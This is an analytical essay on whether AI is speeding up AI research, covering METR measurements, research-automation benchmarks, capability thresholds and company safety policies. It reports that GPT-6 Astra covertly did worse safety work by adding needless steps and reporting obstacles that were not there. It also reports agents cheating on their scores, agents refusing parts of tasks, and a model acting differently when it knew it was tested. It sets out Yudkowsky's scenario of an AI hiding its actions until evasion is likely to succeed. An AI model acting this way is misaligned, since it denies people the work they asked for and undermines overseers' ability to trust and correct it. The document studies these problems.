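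When METR tried to repeat the trial in late 2025, it found that AI made programmers about 6% faster across the whole sample. But METR reported in February 2026 that the method no longer worked properly, because programmers were choosing which tasks to submit and leaving out those they did not want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

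This selection lowers the estimate, because if the tasks on which AI saves 18 hours never enter the trial, it measures only tasks on which AI makes little difference. In its progress report for the same month, METR concluded that newer models probably do speed programmers up, but that the trial could no longer reliably measure by how much. Self-reports therefore likely overstate the speedup, and the later trial likely understates it.

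METR added a survey as a cheaper complement. Its May 2026 questionnaire has one question about how much faster people work with AI and three about how much more value they produce, since the two can differ widely. METR calls surveys flawed but useful, and says their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The assessment at Anthropic avoids part of this problem because it starts from how good the models became rather than how productive people felt.

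### A change of rate

METR found faster progress, not a discontinuity. In one year, Anthropic made progress that would have taken 1.9 years at the earlier rate. Even if the whole gain had come in a single step at the end of that year, the formula that AI Impacts uses for sudden jumps would put it at 0.9 years of earlier progress, or 1.8 years at the top of the confidence interval. AI Impacts only counts jumps of at least ten years. Epoch AI found a one-off jump with reasoning models that looks more like a discontinuity, but it came from a training method and not from AI help with research.

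Doubling the pace is still a large change. If the doubled pace lasts for five years, Anthropic will make as much progress as it would have made in ten at the earlier rate. If the pace doubles again each year, Anthropic will make 62 years' worth of progress in those five years.

At Anthropic, AI seems to have sped up progress by more than half while researchers were still using it mainly as an assistant. This counts against the view that AI will help little until it reaches a critical threshold, though it does not refute it. Defenders of the view can reply that the threshold is still ahead, and that AI just below it would also multiply researchers' work, as a nuclear pile just below criticality multiplies the neutrons put into it. But the speedup is not evidence for a threshold, because none of it happened abruptly.

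What METR saw inside the company best fits the view that AI speeds up research gradually. Each model was somewhat more useful than the last, researchers adopted it immediately, and the pace of research rose over about a year.

Whether progress can keep accelerating depends on where the speedup came from. In the earlier example with returns to research of 1.5, feedback from better software raised the pace of progress by only about 9% a year when AI supplied half the research effort. METR's figures imply that AI raised it by about 70% in a year. On that model, most of the increase must have come from AI taking on much more of the work, and only a small part from improvements that build on one another. Gains from AI taking on more work can continue only until it does nearly everything. After that, only improvements that build on one another could keep progress accelerating, and METR's finding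 is little evidence of how strong that effect is.

It also remains possible that the feedback loop dies down, since a boost to research effort can raise the pace for a time even when the feedback gain is well below 1. In that case, the pace should level off as AI's contribution stops growing. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, which counts against an early end to the speedup. But METR has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and nobody outside can check the analysis.

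### Forecasts compared with events

The acceleration came sooner than some careful forecasters had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who was surprised that so many people, including METR, found the result surprising. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model about six weeks earlier. Greenblatt was roughly right if the true figure for AI's contribution is near the bottom of METR's range, but if it is near 1.7, the increase was more than twice the largest he predicted.

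*AI 2027* had predicted much faster progress. Its *Takeoff Forecast* puts the last milestone, when AI makes AI research about 2,000 times as fast, in December 2027 or April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecasters warn that these dates depend heavily on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

People disagree on whether events are ahead of that scenario or behind it. Second Thoughts reports that earlier in 2026 the scenario's writers judged things to be moving about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that pace, the 19 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to November 2026 would have covered about 12 months of its story. But Mowshowitz reads METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

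Both can be right, because the 65% is an overall score for many predictions, while Mowshowitz looks only at how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts includes the argument that this speedup is the most important part of the forecast, since everything dramatic in the scenario follows from it. The scenario's multiplier also applies only to software research, whereas METR's figure covers overall progress, including the contribution from growing compute. If compute accounts for a third of progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 times corresponds to software research going about twice as fast.

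Even so, a factor of two is far from 2,000, and being on schedule at the start is weak evidence about the rest, because most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes after AI can replace human programmers and then researchers. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His projection relies on a short series of data whose early values were close to zero, and it assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

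Christiano forecast in 2022 that AI would be valuable in many other kinds of work before it could do most AI research. AI companies' revenue is one way to check this, since customers would not keep paying for systems that weren't useful. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

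This looks like an acceleration, but much of it comes from adding up companies that grow at different speeds. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

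Revenue growth of this size supports Christiano's expectation, but it falls well short of the economic transformation he described. AI research seems to have sped up earlier relative to the rest of the economy than he expected, perhaps because AI companies adopt their own models first and because much of their work is programming.

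## Which parts of research still depend on people

A research project involves choosing a question, designing experiments, writing and running code, interpreting the results and dropping approaches that have failed. If AI does all but one or two of these steps well, a single advance could speed up research abruptly, because the steps people still do limit the pace of the whole project. If AI is instead improving at every step together, each new model should take over a little more of the work.

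### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much AI can do without help. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. The horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. A 12-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model needs.

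| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. At that pace, a task length of 12 hours in early 2026 would reach a 40-hour working week about seven months later, and a working month in the first half of 2027.

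METR could only give a lower limit for Mythos Preview's time horizon because the model was near the top of what METR's tasks could measure. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, which much research lacks. On OpenAI's own research tasks, models did much worse than Naam had expected from METR's tests. The time horizon also combines many tasks in one number, so it can keep rising while models remain poor at a necessary skill.

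### Writing code and running experiments

AI is strongest at engineering. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding problems that staff gave it had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to a debugging setting. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days.

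Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up nearly as much.

People still check much of what AI produces. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and the company now also has Claude review every change. In a test on old code, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

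In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz lists the five tests behind the rating. The model must find out why an experiment failed, speed up a calculation on a chip, train a small language model in less time, improve a trained model on a fixed budget, and compete in machine learning competitions. Mowshowitz calls the result on training a small language model a huge jump, and sees it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from helping a little to helping a great deal once it is good enough at a task. But a jump in one research skill can leave a general index almost unchanged. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra was barely ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol, which was not rated "High".

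All five tests set the goal in advance, so they reveal little about whether a model can choose a good one.

### Designing experiments when the goal is fixed

When people supply a question and a way to score the answer, AI can now design the experiments too. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem was how to train a strong model when all the supervision comes from a weaker one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

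share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. Anthropic then ran nine agents in parallel for five days, and they recovered 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not fully carry over to models of the size Anthropic sells.

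In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten measurable faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sharing their scores. On all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

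For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

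Their other comparison is fairer. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so human guidance about where to start had no measurable benefit on this kind of problem.

One reason may be that failed attempts used so little compute. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take about 75 hours of one chip's time, so an agent can try many poor ideas. If each attempt took weeks on thousands of chips, choosing good ideas would matter far more. The agents also tried a narrow range of methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published approach.

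Much of the human judgement had gone into the tests. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, their gains did not generalise. A score also needs protection from the agents trying to raise it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky result.

The study also came close to showing an AI improving its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, and was allowed only to create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training for good behaviour, scored 72%. This shows that a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one. However, the work made the stronger model safer,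 not more capable, so it is not evidence that a weaker model could improve the abilities that drive the feedback loop.

### Open-ended research

The results are much worse when nobody supplies a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public and the paper's own authors grade its answer. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

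The research questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data reaching a model built for tables has shifted from earlier data. Claude Opus 4.8 was to try to write a paper on each question good enough for the conference. For each, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments, access to the web and several AI reviewers.

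The authors rejected both results, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1, though they found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents had done all the engineering. They read widely, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing.

The agents' problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but settled on one after five. The tables agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, using small tests on data it had artificially shifted. With about 110 hours left, it committed to a paper arguing that the signals it was looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this step "a huge leap". The agents gave up individual ideas too easily, but neither restarted the project.

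The agents also interpreted criticism poorly. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. AI's lead in engineering over the rest of research was therefore larger than most of these specialists had thought.

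A rerun of the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own coding tool, had most of the same problems. The agent used up its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one on a larger scale. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which the Claude agent had used only for some final checks.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. These factors probably did not turn good papers into rejections, since the agents' own reviewers rejected the papers too. The larger limitation is that stronger models have come out since August.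 Pilot runs in which Opus 4.8 did not reason at length were clearly worse than the final runs, so better models may well do better.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of judgement, which is choosing what to do next in a research session. It took 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better.

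Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so these figures do not mean that Claude had better judgement than they did. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview scored 64% on the weak choices and 20% on the strong ones, more than two-thirds of the researchers' choices would have to be weak for it to beat them overall. It could still be a valuable adviser, because a second suggestion can help a researcher who is about to waste a day.

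### Judging which research is worth doing

Choosing between whole projects seems to be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and for which the researchers were highly confident.

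Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the preferred proposal 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time and was the only model they found to be above chance, though only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at long practical tasks, scored close to chance.

The margin of error is about 10 points for each model, so the test cannot rank them. But if judgement were improving as fast as coding, the best models should be scoring well above chance by now.

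The human judgments used for comparison are also unreliable. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagrees with the researchers is not necessarily wrong. Some evidence also suggests that the format lowered the models' scores. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, it may have given too much weight to how well each one answered it.

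### The share of research that Claude leads

Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% roughly half a year earlier. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" roughly corresponds to the stage of supervised projects.

A rise this steep can come from gradual improvement as well as from AI suddenly gaining a missing ability. Suppose AI can lead a ten-step project only if it gets every step right. If it succeeds at each step 63% of the time, it completes about 1% of projects. At 87% per step, it completes about 25%.

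The estimate is also compatible with the rejected papers. A quarter of a company's research could consist of projects with a clear target, such as making training faster or raising a test score, and agents are already good at those. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. This matters because the share Claude can lead will level off early if most of the remaining work is open-ended.

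### Uneven effort on safety research

An AI system may also help less than it could. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the people who requested it. Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that staff had noticed the model adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning working solutions, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project on AI sabotage was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

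OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The tasks in each pair had technically identical code, but different names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

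OpenAI looked for the source of the gap by leaving out more and more of the runs:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which the model had some ethical doubts but never wrote down a decision to do less. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research. Excessive caution is the most likely explanation, since safety research often involves things that models learn to avoid, such as training another model to evade a monitor.

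In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that the safety figure may be a lower bound, because most of the shortfall in the experiment occurred without any such decision appearing in the reasoning.

If this pattern persisted, AI would speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and a single acceleration factor would hide the difference. The pattern is not universal, since Claude worked effectively on the ten faults in the August study. But it complicates tests of research ability, because a model may score badly through lack of effort. TASTE uses only safety proposals, so poor results there may not show how well a model would judge other research.

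### Is judgement the last bottleneck?

Anthropic describes the remaining human advantage as research taste: knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. The shadow evaluations closely support this description. The agents started with sensible hypotheses and capable engineering, but then trusted weak results and failed to start over. If this is right, better coding will add less and less to research until AI acquires taste, which could happen abruptly.

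Anthropic doubts that taste matters so much. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, research could become up to 20 times as fast under Amdahl's law, even with people still doing all the direction-setting. Kwa's central estimate of the gain in researchers' output was only 2.5 times, so something else must be limiting research at present.

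Time spent is a poor measure of importance here, though, because a bad choice of direction wastes all the work that follows. Anthropic also reports that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue, so choosing well matters more now that ideas are easier to carry out.

The evidence that AI's judgement is improving along with its other abilities is strongest for small decisions, where Claude went from 51% to 64% in about five months. For choices between whole projects, almost every model tested on TASTE scored close to chance. "Judgement" is probably several abilities that are improving at different speeds. AI is doing best where it can quickly and reliably learn whether a choice was right, and worst where finding out takes months or depends on expert opinion.

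An abrupt change would then be more likely to come from a new source of feedback than from a new mental faculty. If developers found a reliable way to score open-ended research, they could train models to do it, as they already do with code. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility because the AI reviewers saw the flaws that the agents failed to fix. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may just reject everything. The results from TASTE give little reason to trust AI reviewers yet. A fair test would also need some good papers, on questions whose answers the reviewers had never seen.

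## Whether smooth progress could still have sudden consequences

METR could follow Anthropic's progress one model at a time because the company shared scores for models it had not released. Outsiders see only the released models, and most outsiders care more about what those models do than about their scores. They could therefore experience a jump even if ability rose smoothly inside the company.

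### The gap between internal and public models

An AI company can use a new model in its own research long before anyone else has access. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of Anthropic, the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

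Suppose the ability of a company's best internal model rises by two points a month on some index, and the company releases each model four months after staff start using it. The best public model is then eight points behind. If progress doubles in speed and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 16 points. If the pace doubles again, it grows to 32.

When a company releases nothing for a while, outsiders get the accumulated gain all at once. After eight months at twice the earlier pace, a single release would bring 16 months of progress. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the eight months that passed, which leaves a jump of eight months, far short of ten years. Even so, customers, competitors and the people who protect computer systems would have to adapt to all 16 months of progress at once. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, notes that Mythos found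 thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Unreleased models can also make a change in the rate of progress harder to see, as they did at Anthropic. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers. Although that figure is rough, it means a company may achieve much more than its customers even with the same model.

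Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, reduces this gap in knowledge. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

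Anthropic decides that itself, so the 30 days may start late. The policy automatically includes internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research, but not those that only assist researchers. An assistant that greatly sped up research could therefore stay out of the reports for longer, unless Anthropic judged that it significantly raised the risk.

### When a small gain crosses a line

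AI Impacts uses the term "payoff threshold" for a point at which a small technical gain brings a large gain in value, such as when a slightly better boat can finally reach the next island. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed such thresholds in their debate, where Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, but the original AlphaFold was not.

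Mathematics may be a more recent case. According to 80,000 Hours, METR has observed that AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI is now solving famous open problems. One explanation is that a problem stays open until its proof is complete, so a modest gain in skill can be enough to turn a failed attempt into a historic result.

AI Impacts replies that the extra cost of reaching a valuable threshold offsets much of the gain, and this should also apply to research assistants. If a model that can work unattended overnight is worth far more than one that can't, a company will pay for repeated attempts and extra checks to have one early. The first reliable system will then be expensive, and its benefits will grow as it gets cheaper. AI Impacts considers the threshold argument weak, and adds that even if jumps in value were common, someone would still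 have to explain why AI was especially likely to cause one.

The "human-competition threshold" is one proposed explanation of how smooth progress could have sudden consequences. People do nearly all the world's intellectual work, so going from slightly worse than people to slightly better could greatly increase AI's value, even if nothing special happens to the technology at that point. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, so AI overtakes them at different times, and that AI's advantage varies from task to task, so an employer can use it for some tasks and people for others.

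Costs also make the change smoother. Suppose an hour of a researcher's work costs $100, while AI can do the same work for $120, and its price falls by 10% a month. After two months, the AI costs about $97, so a company that switches saves only 3%. Employment might change abruptly, but the savings would grow gradually. The supply of workers is a better reason to expect a jump, because experienced researchers are scarce, while a company can run as many copies of an AI as its chips allow.

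Yudkowsky also thinks people's decisions can have thresholds. A slightly weaker AI may not produce the exciting result that persuades a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. This was more plausible in 2021 than now, since the leading companies already spend far more than that without waiting for such a result.

### An AI that waits until it can hide its actions

Yudkowsky describes another threshold, which affects what an AI chooses to do. He imagines an AI that knows its developers would stop it from getting what it wants. While it could hide only 95% of what its actions meant, it would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught. It would act once it was very certain that it could hide everything. Its behaviour would therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide its actions improved smoothly. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could go from the first stage to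 the second in as little as two hours.

A small improvement in an AI's ability to hide its actions could sharply change its behavior. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps and fails if any one of them is discovered. If each step has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has an 8% chance of staying hidden. At 99% per step, the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. An AI that would act only if it had at least a 90% chance of success would behave well until it could hide each step about 99.8% of the time.

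This seriously challenges the gradual view, which predicts that a slightly weaker system will have a slightly milder effect, because in this case the weaker system has a reason to have no visible effect. Yudkowsky also expects developers to misread the early signs. A model that has learned to avoid doing anything its operators would notice may look like one that has learned to behave well.

However, the argument requires an AI that has such a goal, keeps it hidden in every copy, and can accurately judge how well it is hiding it. The AI must also be willing to wait, even though its developers may soon replace it with a model that has different goals. If some copies or versions act too early, people get a warning.

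Current models have shown such warning signs. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had seen its models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but thought these known behaviours were unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. These results suggest that partial concealment comes before complete concealment, as the gradual view predicts, but also that partial concealment makes tests for anything worse less reliable. They don't show that Astra had a hidden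 plan.

### Fewer weeks to check each generation

Faster progress can cause trouble even without a threshold if safety work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose each new generation of models represents what used to be six months of progress, and a safety team needs twelve months to develop a reliable way to detect sabotage by AI.

| Pace of AI progress | Time between generations | New generations during the project | Progress during the project, at the earlier pace |
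|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 26 weeks | 2 | 1 year |
| 2 times | 13 weeks | 4 | 2 years |
| 4 times | 6.5 weeks | 8 | 4 years |

If new generations arrive four times as fast as before, the model the team started with is eight generations old by the time the team finishes its work. No generation was a larger step than before, but the method may no longer work.

AI can speed up the safety project too, though perhaps not all of it. Suppose four of the twelve months are spent on things AI can't speed up, such as construction or waiting for outside reviewers. If the other eight months of work speed up as much as AI progress does, the project takes eight months when progress is twice as fast and six months when it is four times as fast. The number of new AI generations during the project still rises from 2 to 2.7 and then to 4.

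Anthropic's procedures include delays of this kind. It asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days of receiving it, and its reports can be up to six months apart. If AI progress became four times faster, 30 days would bring as much progress as four months did before, and six months would bring as much as two years did.

Mistakes also take time to find. Benzinga reports that Claude agents once refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability have begun to saturate, so somebody has to develop harder ones while the models keep improving.

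The example is too pessimistic when safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. A monitoring system built for one model may need only small changes to work on its successor. The danger is greatest when a new model behaves in ways the old tests don't cover.

In a July 2026 letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 staff at the leading AI companies also warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, only for the option to slow down later.

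### Where companies draw the line

A safety policy that waits until AI research is fully automated could miss this acceleration, because faster research is enough to shorten the time between model generations. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this kind of acceleration. Anthropic had argued in the report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

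METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. By then METR also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and recommended measures that would give earlier warning of progress.

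Anthropic's policy of July 2026 covers partial automation explicitly. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases:

- **Replacement.** Its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

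Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so effective compute must grow 81-fold in a single year to count as doubling. The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, which makes the test stricter than a comparison with an average year.

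The words "observes or expects" make the threshold more useful as a warning, because Anthropic can act on a forecast about its next models without waiting for a full year of faster progress.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached the threshold, but was less confident of this than before. On November 2, it told investors in a stock-market filing that it might soon reach it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had not yet identified any current model as having crossed it. The company also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly. Three days later, METR published its finding of roughly doubled progress, and METR's Ajeya Cotra said the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

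By November 10, Anthropic had changed its position. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reports that Anthropic treated the threshold as met in its updated filing. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic based this on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said only that it was evaluating the implications.

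Anthropic's official answer thus went from no to yes within three months, while its private figures in August already implied an acceleration of 1.97. A fixed threshold can turn a smooth trend into a sudden change in a company's obligations, which is useful only if the company has prepared for them. The measures Anthropic plans for this threshold include two that would take more than a week to put in place: ambitious research into defending its models against the best-resourced attackers, and detailed logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

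Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would determine how fast AI advances. It commits to delaying development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That condition is hard to meet when several companies have similarly capable models.

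OpenAI uses ratings to mark capability thresholds. *2027*, an essay by therandomarchivist, gives figures from the tests behind GPT-6.2 Astra's "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Astra cut the time needed to train a small language model by an average of 42.87%, making training about 1.75 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not receive the rating, cut it by 14.59%, making training about 1.17 times as fast. OpenAI still released Astra, with tighter internal security and what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

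### The slowdown of November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company aimed to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a particular incident. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

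Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing, listed among the risks to investors.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

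The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated the effect of both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is probably small mainly because staff and their AI assistants can keep improving the training methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November.

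A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every generation:

| Waiting period, if kept throughout takeoff | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

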